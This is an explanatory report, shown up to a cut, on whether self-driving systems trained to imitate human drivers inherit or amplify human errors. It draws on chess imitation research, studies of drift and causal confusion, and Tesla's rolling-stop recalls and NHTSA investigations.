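The claim that copying can remove errors has a mathematical basis. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word "transcendence" for a model that learns only to imitate a group of people, whom they call experts, and yet outperforms the best of them. In their setting, $k$ experts contribute equally to the data, and $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that expert $i$ takes action $y$ in situation $x$. A perfect imitator learns the average of the experts:

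$$\bar f(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y\mid x)$$

Their first result is that plain sampling from this average never produces transcendence in this setting. The imitator's expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

The second result is that sampling at a low enough temperature outperforms the best expert if and only if always choosing the most likely action under the experts' average does. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a majority vote, in which the experts outvote each other's mistakes as long as they make different ones.

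The paper then proves that the condition holds in two cases. In the first, a single expert acts correctly except that, with some probability, the expert picks an action at random. Suppose one of ten possible actions is right, and the expert picks at random 90 percent of the time. The expert still takes the right action 19 percent of the time and each wrong one only 9 percent of the time. A system that always takes the expert's most likely action is therefore right every time, even though the expert is wrong 81 percent of the time. In the second case, several experts each act well in their own part of the domain and at random elsewhere. Combining them gives a policy that acts well everywhere.

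The proofs assume that data is unlimited, that the experts all face the same range of situations, and that every test situation could also occur in training. Chess games break these assumptions because most positions after the opening occur only once, so the team also ran an experiment in which they trained networks to predict the next move in games from Lichess, a chess website. The games came from a database of about a billion played in 2023. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300 and a third up to 1,500. None was told which moves were good. Each then played 300 games against a standard chess program.

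At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always picks its most likely move, the first two networks reached ratings of around 1,500. This was about 500 points above the best player in the first network's data and 200 above the best in the second's. Most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the weakest network, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this pattern if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

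The third network did not surpass the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data were not varied enough, and they found that players' choices in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. In their explanation, a player rated 1,000 behaves like a player rated 1,500 with random mistakes added, but a player rated 1,500 does not behave like a noisy version of one rated 2,000. The vote can remove random mistakes, but not those that come from the players' lack of understanding.

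The typical driver obeys red lights apart from occasional random mistakes, so a vote among drivers gives a lawful result. At an empty stop sign, though, the typical driver rolls through fairly consistently. If the score is the share of full stops, the best demonstrator in the 1,000 passes may score 100 percent, while sampling scores 20 percent. When the choice is between stopping and rolling, the likeliest action is rolling, which scores zero. Zhang and colleagues' condition therefore fails, and lowering the temperature makes the car worse because it rolls through more often.

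Later work clarified how much a copying system's accuracy depends on people making different mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional people and places and simulated experts who wrote about it. Each expert had some facts wrong, independently of the others. With 100 experts who each had only 20 percent of the facts right, a language model that learned from all of them answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

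Abreu and her co-workers then note that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't be relied on to correct them. They write that a model can also improve on its sources when people contribute more data on the things they do well. Lawyers, for instance, are more likely than other people to write about law. This seems unlikely to help at stop signs, because the drivers recorded most often at a quiet junction probably live nearby and may be the most used to finding it empty.

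### Why driving habits are less independent than chess errors

A chess blunder usually hurts the player who makes it, and players try to avoid blunders. With dozens of legal moves available, two weak players who both miss the best one may well choose different bad ones, so their errors split the vote. Drivers choose a rolling stop because it saves a few seconds and usually goes unpunished. Everyone at the sign has the same reason to choose it, and if the only alternative is a full stop, all the drivers who roll through are voting for the same error.

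Chess players share errors too, so the contrast is not complete. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied positions with at most six pieces, for which computers have worked out the correct result of every move. The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time remaining, so some positions lead many players to blunder.

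McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found the same kind of regularity in complete chess games. Each network in their Maia family learned from players at one level and plays the move a human would most likely make. The networks matched human moves up to about 53 percent of the time, and they predicted even large mistakes better than networks that had learned by playing against themselves. A separate network, given positions that hundreds of people had faced, could predict with some success whether a large share of them would make a mistake. If most players choose the same bad move in a position, a majority vote preserves it. Zhang and colleagues' networks played better than the people they learned from because enough of the other errors were scattered across different moves.

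Whether a human error averages out depends on how many drivers make it in the same situation, and only indirectly on whether they meant to. For example, if a tree hides a stop sign, most drivers may miss it. Each would consider this a lapse, but in the recordings it would look like a habit of driving through that junction without stopping, and a policy that also couldn't see the sign would learn to do the same.

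A company can make lawful behavior the majority in its recordings by choosing careful drivers who all stop at stop signs, as ChauffeurNet's experts presumably did. But a small group of employees with the same training may also share the same blind spots, and adding more recordings from them would not correct those.

### What driving models show so far

Research on driving gives some support for the averaging. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and their co-workers used 45 minutes of recorded traffic on a Los Angeles highway to compare behaviour cloning with a method that adds a second network, the critic. The critic learns to tell the policy's driving from human driving, and the policy learns to drive so that the critic can't. They found that the policy closest to the human data on collisions and driving off the road did not match it on hard braking, because it "rarely takes extreme actions".

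These policies braked hard less often than human drivers, as one would expect if rare actions tend to disappear. But the policies sampled their actions, which would have kept hard braking at the human rate if they had learned human behavior perfectly, so the loss must have come from imperfect training. Hard braking is often the right thing to do, so a policy that drops it along with distracted driving loses a response it may need in an emergency.

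Another experiment in the same paper simulated drivers with four styles, from passive to aggressive. A policy trained with a critic kept the style it started with for about 10 seconds, then drifted towards an average. *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior* (Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) had earlier given a mathematical reason to expect some averaging. When one policy has to represent drivers who differ, the best fit averages how often each driver takes each action in each situation. At the stop sign, this kind of average would keep the 80–20 split, as sampling does, rather than produce a compromise speed of 4 miles an hour.

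More recent traffic simulators, in which networks trained on recorded traffic control many cars at once, provide examples but no rates. *SceneDiffuser++* (2025) shows simulated cars obeying traffic lights in a set of illustrated scenes, but does not count violations. Most drivers obey traffic lights, so this behavior fits the prediction that a copying system keeps what the majority does. It would also fit a system that had learned the law.

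*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) compares SUMO, a simulator that uses hand-written driving rules, with several learned simulators. In one scene, a car controlled by the learned simulator TrafficBotsV1.5 leaves a side road without stopping at the stop sign or yielding, and turns across the junction at the same time as a car from the main road.

Neither example includes the rate at which people in the recordings broke the same rule. To test for amplification, researchers would need to count full stops in the human data, run the trained policy at the same signs with the same traffic, and compare the two rates, ideally at several sampling temperatures. Amplification of driving habits is still a prediction based on arithmetic and chess. It is also doubtful that the TrafficBots car inherited its error. Most human drivers who skip the full stop do so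 when nothing is coming, but this car had another vehicle in front of it. A third car in the same simulated scene left the road and kept going, which it is unlikely to have learned from human drivers.

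## Errors that come from copying badly

If a self-driving car pulls out of a side road in front of other traffic, but the drivers it learned from never did that, the fault lies in the copying, and removing bad driving from the recordings won't fix it. Researchers have described four ways a policy can learn from good driving and still drive badly. Most of this work was done before 2025 on much smaller networks than today's, so it also matters which of these problems remain in recent models.

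### Drift

Recordings of good drivers mostly show a car where it should be. Once a policy trained on them is driving, its own actions determine the situations it faces next. If it steers a little wide, it reaches a position the recorded drivers were rarely in. It was trained on few examples of that position, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

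Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell, the same Bagnell who later described Aurora's system, worked out how bad this can get. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Suppose a drive consists of $T$ decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the policy's average rate of departing from the expert's action, in situations that the expert reached. If $J(\pi)$ is the policy's expected total cost and $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's, then

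$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

If a policy has an average error rate of 0.0001 over 1,000 decisions, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, its total penalty can exceed the expert's by up to 100 on average. In the worst case, all the errors fall on the first decision. A 10 percent chance of going wrong there, with no errors afterwards, still averages 0.0001 per decision. If the car never recovers, it receives the full penalty of 1 at all 1,000 steps, and 10 percent of 1,000 is 100.

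The bound grows much more slowly for a policy that has a low error rate in the situations it reaches by itself:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=1$ and the same numbers as before, the extra cost is at most 0.1. If the expert needs ten costly steps to undo a mistake, $u$ is about 10 and the limit rises to 1. If nobody can undo the mistake, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage disappears.

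Ross and colleagues' training method is called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Engineers first train a policy on recordings of an expert driving, then let the policy drive. The expert labels each situation the policy reached with the action they would have taken. The engineers add these labels to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat the process. This gives the policy examples of how to recover from its own mistakes.

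Later theory suggests that drift is not inevitable. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that behaviour cloning alone can keep the growth of errors linear if it uses a loss like the cross-entropy described earlier. Their proof assumes that one network makes all the decisions, that it can represent the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human drivers vary in what they do, and when the expert varies, errors can again grow quadratically unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Steering and speed are also continuous, and *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can then grow exponentially with time, even in systems that look harmless. It also gives evidence that behaviour cloning avoids this if the expert's data are spread widely enough.

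Drift still affects recent driving models. Developers often compare them on NAVSIM, a test that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded moment, so the model never has to recover from its own errors. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined six leading models. The four that had NAVSIM scores planned 86 to 95 percent of its turns successfully. But when all six drove by themselves in simulators built from real recordings, they passed only 36 percent of turns on average. Replays of the human drives passed 88 to 100 percent.

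Gao and colleagues then rotated the car by 4 degrees as it entered the junction. This made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had otherwise passed, though only when the rotation was towards one side, which differed between models. They also took 71 failed turns and corrected each plan by the car's heading error, usually less than 2 degrees. This rescued 36 of the turns, while rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued 3. The models could plan a turn from where a human driver would be, but didn't correct their own small errors.

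A lane-keeping model initially passed 19 percent of the turns in one simulator. Training on human recordings raised this to 51 percent, and a version of DAgger, which trains a model on situations it reached by itself, raised it to 76 percent. The final model still failed about half the turns in two other simulators. None of these models is known to drive a robotaxi. Companies such as Waymo and Tesla also train in simulation, where a model can encounter the results of its own mistakes. Drift is therefore probably less common in their cars, but neither company has published a comparable test.

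### Causal confusion

A network can also predict human drivers' actions accurately by relying on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, the driver brakes for a pedestrian, and the light is on in almost every frame that shows braking. A network given images of both the road and the dashboard can predict braking from the light alone. When that network drives, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so nothing triggers the braking and the car continues towards the pedestrian. If engineers cover the dashboard in the images, the network has to use the pedestrian instead.

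One sign of this kind of error is that extra information makes the driving worse. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, in which researchers trained two networks that were identical except that one also received the car's recent path. That network predicted human driving better on recordings it hadn't trained on. But when it drove, it needed over twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30) and had almost twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although the collision counts varied a lot. Recent movement predicts a driver's next action well because drivers usually carry on doing what they were doing, so a car that relies on it too much will carry on when it should stop.

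In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5, an Nvidia driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. They built pairs of simulated scenes that differed only in whether a stationary obstacle blocked the lane. With the obstacle present, 58.1 percent of the model's planned paths ran into it. From outside, such a collision could look like the mistake of a distracted driver who noticed the hazard too late.

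The model had registered the obstacle, since a simple decoder could tell almost perfectly from its internal visual data whether one was there. But deleting the record of the car's recent speed shifted the plan along the road about ten times as far as blanking out the cameras did. The model's written reasoning also had little effect on the plan. When the team turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

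Alpamayo-1.5 could brake. When Cercola and colleagues supplied the obstacle's exact position and steered the planning step away from it, without retraining, the share of paths that hit it fell to 14.5 percent. They also explain that ordinary tests can miss the fault because human drivers seldom get into a position where they must brake for something stationary in their lane, so recordings contain few such cases. The model therefore probably didn't learn to hit obstacles from people.

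A model's explanation of its driving is poor evidence of why it erred. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests models with questions about which road users are influencing the car and how its path should change when the scene changes. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) found that accuracy on the questions was unrelated to accuracy in predicting the path.

### Inertia

A special case of causal confusion makes a car stay stopped when it should go. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light and the system records ten frames a second. About 300 frames show the car stopped, and only one shows the driver starting to accelerate. A policy that receives the car's speed as an input can be right almost every time by predicting that a stopped car will stay stopped. When that policy drives, the car may stay stopped after the light turns green.

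Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) measured this in the CARLA simulator in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. Their networks learned from a program that had access to the exact positions of all other road users. It obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions, so the networks had no bad driving to inherit. The researchers trained them on 2, 10, 50 or 100 hours of its driving and tested them on 25 routes with no, moderate and dense traffic, including in a town and in weather absent from the training data. They counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least the last 8 seconds before time ran out.

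The share of runs that failed this way increased with the amount of training data, because more recordings of the same kind strengthened the association between being stopped and staying stopped. In most conditions, training on just 10 hours of recordings gave the best results. To weaken the association, the team also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which pushed it to use cues such as traffic lights and free space. In the new town and weather, the share of successful runs on empty streets rose from 66 to 90 percent, but some cars still got stuck. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that speeding a car up to keep it from getting stuck can cause collisions.

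Codevilla and colleagues also compared two networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting numbers and the order of the training examples. One hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop when nothing threatened it. Although both had learned from the same demonstrator, a passenger might have called the first reckless and the second timid.

Some recent models still stall, though perhaps for other reasons. In Gao and colleagues' tests of six models, Alpamayo 1.5 stalled on 30 percent of turns in one simulator and 16 percent in another, and they did not establish why. UniAD, another of the models, never stalled.

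### The imitation gap

A policy can also go wrong because its inputs lack information that the human drivers used. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb, stops, and waves a driver on, and the driver goes. If the policy's inputs include the pedestrian's position but not the gesture, the recording shows a driver passing someone standing in the road. The driver acted reasonably, but the policy learns that it is sometimes fine to pass people in the road, without the information needed to tell when.

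Researchers call this difference in information the imitation gap. *IGDrivSim* illustrates it with a maze in which the demonstrator always knew where the goal was and went straight there. The learner could see only a small area around itself and needed to search for the goal, but the demonstrations never showed searching, so it did badly. When the demonstrator had the same limited view, the learner quickly learned a good strategy.

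Some of the benchmark's driving tests limited the simulated car's view to a circle of 4 or 6 metres, or to a 120-degree cone reaching 4 metres. Others added random errors, typically about 3 metres, to the car's position, or hid other vehicles 70 percent of the time. Policies trained only by behaviour cloning collided in about 22 percent of scenes with the full view and 25 percent with the cone. The smaller circle also raised the collision rate, but the position errors made almost no difference.

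These are small effects for such severe restrictions, so the driving results are weaker evidence for the imitation gap than the maze is. *IGDrivSim* argues that even the full view leaves a gap, since human drivers can hear a horn and the simulated car can't, but this experiment doesn't show how much of the 22 percent was due to that difference. Adding penalties for collisions and leaving the road made the policies safer.

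Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found a larger effect by restricting the demonstrator instead. Their demonstrator was a program that drove in the CARLA simulator with complete information, so it could brake for a pedestrian whom the learner's cameras couldn't see. They changed it to react only to what those cameras could show, and to slow down at night and in heavy rain. The program drove as well as before, but the policy that learned from it improved from 22.5 to 34.1 on a 100-point scale that combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. On a second test with shorter routes, the policy gained only about one point. Engineers can't restrict what a human driver sees and hears in this way, so a company that trains its cars on human driving has to give the car better inputs or correct the policy afterwards.

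### Telling copying errors from inherited ones

A company can look for copying errors by putting the policy in the situations its human drivers faced and comparing how often the policy and the drivers make a particular error. If the rates are similar, the policy may well have inherited the error. If the policy often makes an error that the drivers rarely made, something probably went wrong in the copying.

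Suppose a company's cars sometimes drive past pedestrians who have stepped into a crosswalk. Its engineers find 200 such encounters in the demonstrations and recreate them in a simulator with the same speeds, distances and light. They also watch the original videos and note which pedestrians waved the driver on. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Encounters | Demonstrators who drove on | Times the policy drove on |
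|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 56 (28%) | 56 (28%) |
| 50 in which the pedestrian waved the driver on | 48 (96%) | 14 (28%) |
| 150 in which the pedestrian did not | 8 (5%) | 42 (28%) |

The rows after the first point to an imitation gap. The demonstrators nearly always yielded unless the pedestrian waved them on, while the policy drove on at the same rate whether the pedestrian waved or not. If it had copied them properly, it would have driven past about 8 of the 150 people who hadn't waved, instead of 42. An engineer who looked only at the first row, where the totals match exactly, would instead conclude that the car had inherited a human habit. Comparisons between the car and human drivers must therefore use situations that match in everything the human driver responded to, including things the car can't observe.

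If the policy still drives on more often than its demonstrators after the engineers account for waving, they can test for the other mechanisms by changing one thing at a time. If the policy yields when it starts from a demonstrator's exact position and speed, but not when it has driven itself to the crosswalk, the likely cause is drift. If removing the pedestrian barely changes the plan but changing the recorded speed changes it a lot, that suggests causal confusion. The engineers can also retrain the policy on the same recordings with a different random seed. If the error disappears, it probably didn't come from the demonstrators.

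Comparing how often a self-driving car and its human demonstrators make a mistake isn't enough to establish whether the car inherited it. A policy that always takes the most likely action can make a mistake it learned from human drivers more often than they do. The rates could also match for another reason, such as a parked van that hides a pedestrian from drivers and cameras alike. To find out, researchers would have to correct the mistake in the recordings, retrain the policy, and see whether it still makes the mistake.

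People outside the company can compare its cars only with ordinary motorists, and they should at least do so at the same crosswalk. Even if both behave the same way there, that is weaker evidence of copying than the company could get by comparing the car with the drivers it learned from, who may be better than ordinary motorists.

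## Stop signs: Tesla's rolling stops before and after imitation training

People outside Tesla can't retrain its network, but they can compare its cars before and after version 12 of Full Self-Driving, when a network trained on human driving replaced most of the hand-written rules. The cars were already rolling through stop signs in 2020, before that change, because Tesla had designed them to. Imitation therefore can't explain how the rolling stops began.

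### A rolling stop by design

On 20 October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to a small group of owners who were testing Full Self-Driving Beta, as it then called the system. The update added a function named "rolling stop". Tesla later had to describe it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls. The description appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The car would pass a stop sign without halting only if it met seven conditions:

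1. The driver had switched the function on in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road into the intersection has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour.
4. The system detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. The system detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near it.
6. Visibility was good enough on the approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

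If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

This is close to what Feest saw most drivers do in Berkeley, though Tesla's rule was stricter in some ways. About a fifth of the Berkeley drivers didn't stop fully even with cross traffic, whereas the Tesla would always have stopped for a moving car that it detected and classified as relevant.

Tesla didn't explain in its filing why it built the function. Owners had to opt in to a mode called "Assertive", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. The name suggests that Tesla was offering a style of driving. The engineers probably modelled the function on human practice, since no law called for it and a full stop would have been at least as safe. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 miles an hour and continued only if the view was clear.

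NHTSA disagreed and met Tesla on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disable the rolling-stop function with a software update. The agency noted that federal law forbids selling vehicles with unreasonably dangerous defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe".

Tesla told NHTSA that it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. That is weak evidence of safety, because most of the cars had carried the function for four months or less. The number of US cars with the beta software had grown from a few thousand at the end of September 2021 to nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. Some owners presumably never switched the function on.

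Rolling through stop signs is a common human habit, but Tesla's cars did it because engineers specified when they could. Nothing in Tesla's description involves training the car to match human drivers, so this was not an inherited error, though people sometimes treat it as one. The recall also shows how easily a company can remove a designed habit, since Tesla could switch off one function and leave the rest of the software alone.

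### Incomplete stops after the recall

Disabling the function did not end the incomplete stops. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles that had the beta software (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). NHTSA had found in its own tests that in "certain rare circumstances" the cars failed to stop completely at stop signs. They also drove straight on from turn-only lanes, entered intersections on a yellow light without enough caution, and responded poorly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla agreed to the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis". It had received 18 warranty claims that the software might have caused, but knew of no injuries or deaths.

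Tesla had switched off the rolling-stop function a year earlier and would not show version 12 to the public for another six months. According to published accounts, these incomplete stops therefore came from neither deliberate design nor copying people. Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected the cause was the cars' reliance on cameras, which "can miss a lot of things". A car can roll past a stop sign without being taught to if it recognises the sign late or misjudges where the line is.

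To show that imitation made the problem worse, one would need to compare how often the older and newer cars failed to stop. Krisher's report gives no indication of how often the older cars did beyond NHTSA's word "rare."

### Version 12 and the missing full stop

By then, Tesla was working on a different approach. In December 2022, engineer Dhaval Shroff told Musk about a network that would learn from human driving how to choose the car's path, according to *Cars that learn from humans*, a chapter of Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk.

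In April 2023, Musk tried a version with minimal hand-written rules. He drove around Palo Alto for 25 minutes without touching the steering wheel, but tapped the accelerator a couple of times when he thought the car was too cautious, including at a four-way stop where it was "too deferential". Isaacson doesn't say whether the car had stopped fully or was just slow to take its turn, but in either case the network was not simply driving like an impatient motorist.

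Musk demonstrated version 12 on a live stream that August. He said the car had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. Kothari reported that at one intersection the car slowed but drove over the painted stop line without stopping. Tesla had trained the car to imitate people and, by Musk's account, had given it no written rule about stop signs, so the roll is what we would expect if self-driving cars inherit human mistakes. But this was only one roll, and Tesla's older software had also rolled through stop signs.

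Musk's explanation is stronger evidence than the roll itself. He said Tesla had "artificially" trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. If plain imitation had already produced full stops, Tesla would have had nothing to correct. His remark therefore supports the claims that Tesla trained the car to match its drivers and that the car did match them, even though Tesla says it used only clips in which people had handled the situation well. However, Musk has a reason to present the stop-sign law as unrealistic, and he gave no figures for how the network behaved before the correction.

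The same remark weakens the premise that nothing later removes the error. The car that rolled on camera may have been running software from before the correction, or the correction may not have worked at every sign. The published accounts of the drive don't show which is true, or what "artificially" meant in practice. Tesla could have given the network more examples of full stops, penalised it for rolling, or done both.

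### Where the half of one percent comes from

During the drive, Musk said that barely 5 percent of drivers stop completely at stop signs. His companion corrected him to 0.5 percent, according to Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*. Kothari attributes the lower figure to Elluswamy, who cited what appears to be an internal Tesla analysis. Neither account gives the number of drivers, where they were driving or how a stop was defined.

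The figure is lower than every field count in the earlier table, including the 1 percent at signs meant to slow traffic. One possible reason is that a roadside observer may count a barely moving car as stopped, while the car's instruments can detect that its speed never reached zero.

The two accounts also differ in what they say Tesla counted. Kothari writes that 0.5 percent of people actually stop at stop signs, which sounds like a share of all the times that anyone reached one. In Notebookcheck's version, 0.5 percent of drivers come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs. That is a much harder standard. Suppose everyone stops fully at 30 percent of signs, at random. The share of drivers who stop at every one of $n$ signs is then

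$$0.3^n$$

which is 0.8 percent for four signs and 0.2 percent for five. Real drivers differ, and a few may stop every time, so the actual share would probably be higher. But the example shows that 0.5 percent of drivers could stop at every sign they meet even in a town where 30 percent of individual passes are full stops.

Rolling is more common than stopping on either reading, so the difference hardly affects the premise that human drivers commonly roll through stop signs. It matters much more to an engineer trying to correct the network. If only 0.5 percent of the recorded passes were full stops, the engineer would have to weight each one 199 times as heavily as a roll to give stops and rolls equal total weight. If 30 percent were full stops, a weight of about 2.3 would be enough. Musk and Elluswamy mentioned the 0.5 percent figure while complaining about regulation, and it should be treated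 as Tesla's claim until the company publishes the analysis behind it.

### What released versions do at stop signs

In September 2023, Teslarati reported, citing Isaacson, that a federal study was examining whether self-driving cars should be allowed to imitate human behaviour that blurs traffic rules, such as creeping at stop signs. Tesla had already said on its recall page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, that later beta releases would not contain the function.

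That commitment is harder to apply to a trained network. In the older software, the rolling stop was a named function with seven conditions that a regulator could read and question. A network that has learned to roll through stop signs has no such function to remove, so Tesla could comply with the wording of the recall while its cars still rolled. NHTSA would have to judge the network by watching what the car does.

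The most direct account of current behaviour is *FSD vs. Rolling Stops* (2026) by Basenor, a company that sells accessories to Tesla owners. It describes the current software as designed to stop fully at stop signs. It adds that owners have noticed an occasional "double stop", in which the car stops at the line, creeps forward for a better view, and stops again. Basenor gives no counts and names no software version, so this is weak evidence about how reliably the cars stop.

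If the description is accurate, the premise that nothing removes the error is false for rolling stops in today's Teslas. The double stop is also hard to explain as plain copying, because a network trained on drivers who seldom stop even once would have few examples of drivers stopping twice. It seems more likely that Tesla's correction made the car stop at the line, where it couldn't see the crossing traffic, so it had to stop again.

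A car that normally stops at stop signs can still miss one. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reported that a Model 3 in Buena Vista, New Jersey, ran a stop sign and killed Stephen Field, who was 82. Tesla's data confirmed that driver assistance was on. Lambert calls the system "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", so it is unclear whether the car was using Full Self-Driving or the simpler Autopilot. To treat the crash as an inherited error, we would need to know that the imitation-trained network was driving and that the car slowed without stopping, as people do in a rolling stop.

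Researchers could use Feest's method of standing at a junction and counting how many cars stop. With privately owned Teslas, they couldn't tell from the kerb whether the software or the owner was driving. The Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, avoids this problem because it has no steering wheel or pedals. An observer could record how many Cybercabs and how many human drivers stop fully at the same sign when nothing is crossing. This would show whether the robotaxis roll through stop signs as human drivers do, but not what software older Teslas are running.

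### The 2025 investigation into traffic violations

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened it, gives the case number PE25012 and estimates that it covers 2,882,566 vehicles. The agency had identified 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, with 23 injuries and no deaths. It sorted most of the reports into a few types:

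| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports filed under a federal order | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop, or to stay stopped, at a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering opposing lanes or trying to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some complaints alleged more than one of these violations, so the rows can overlap.

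None of the types concerns stop signs. In December 2025 NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. It defined the alleged defect broadly enough to cover any traffic sign, and added violations at railroad crossings. The request mentions stop signs only in the name of a Tesla feature, "Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control".

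This doesn't show that the cars stop properly. NHTSA found these incidents through complaints, crash reports and the press. A driver who rolls through stop signs is unlikely to complain about a car that does the same, and a slow roll through an empty junction rarely causes a crash. NHTSA could therefore have few or no reports of rolling stops even if the cars often made them.

NHTSA's counts of red-light reports aren't enough to test the earlier prediction that a system which copies the most common choice should rarely run red lights, because they don't include how many red lights the cars met or how many violations went unreported. The investigation also covers both the beta and the later supervised versions, so some incidents may involve software from before version 12.

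In at least some of the crashes, the car appears to have stopped completely at the red light and then driven into the intersection, whereas a distracted driver who misses a red light usually doesn't stop for it first. Distraction alone also wouldn't explain why several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to fix the problem.

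Something similar happened during the version 12 live stream. The electric-car news site Electrek reported that the car tried to drive off on red after detecting a green light meant for another lane, and Musk had to intervene. The man beside him said that this version had "a slight regression with traffic lights", which implies that an earlier one had handled them better. If the Joppa cars also read the wrong signal, the fault was in perception, or in matching lights to lanes, and had little to do with human habits. Human drivers can misread confusing lights too, so records of their red-light violations at Joppa would help show whether the junction itself is the problem.

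Alternatively, the network may have learned from drivers at stop signs to wait until the way is clear and then go, and wrongly applied this at red lights. That would be an error in copying, because the drivers knew the difference. Nothing NHTSA has published shows that this happened.

Human drivers probably don't often make the errors in these incidents, such as stopping at a red light and then driving through it, or turning into oncoming traffic. The investigation therefore provides good evidence that Full Self-Driving makes dangerous mistakes, but little evidence that it learned them from people.

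NHTSA may be able to narrow down the causes. For each crash, it asked Tesla what the system had perceived, whether that was correct, and what the car planned to do. If the system registered a red light and planned to go anyway, the fault was in its policy, but if it registered a green light, the fault was in its perception. However, NHTSA did not ask in any of its 11 requests what human driving the network learned from, so even full answers might not show whether an error was inherited from human drivers or introduced in copying them.

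Those answers were due on 19 January 2026. Tesla asked for more time, saying it still had 8,313 records to check by hand and could review about 300 a day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) moved the deadline for most of the questions to 23 February. Tesla also expected to need a second extension for the details of individual incidents, because it could process only about ten a week.

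In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded a different investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, which typically precedes a recall. NHTSA's record identifies that case as PE24031, which concerns poor visibility. NHTSA and Tesla had held a series of meetings about the separate traffic-violation case, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). On 19 October 2026, La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) still listed the review of red-light and wrong-lane incidents among the regulatory concerns facing Tesla.

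Human drivers often speed in active school zones, and a newer petition alleges that Tesla's robotaxis do too. NHTSA began reviewing the petition on 9 October 2026 and has until 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes, and about 1,000 vehicles. If the allegation is true, investigators would need to find out whether the cars failed to recognise that the school-zone limit was in force, or recognised it and drove faster anyway.

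## Crosswalks: why robotaxis do not always stop for pedestrians

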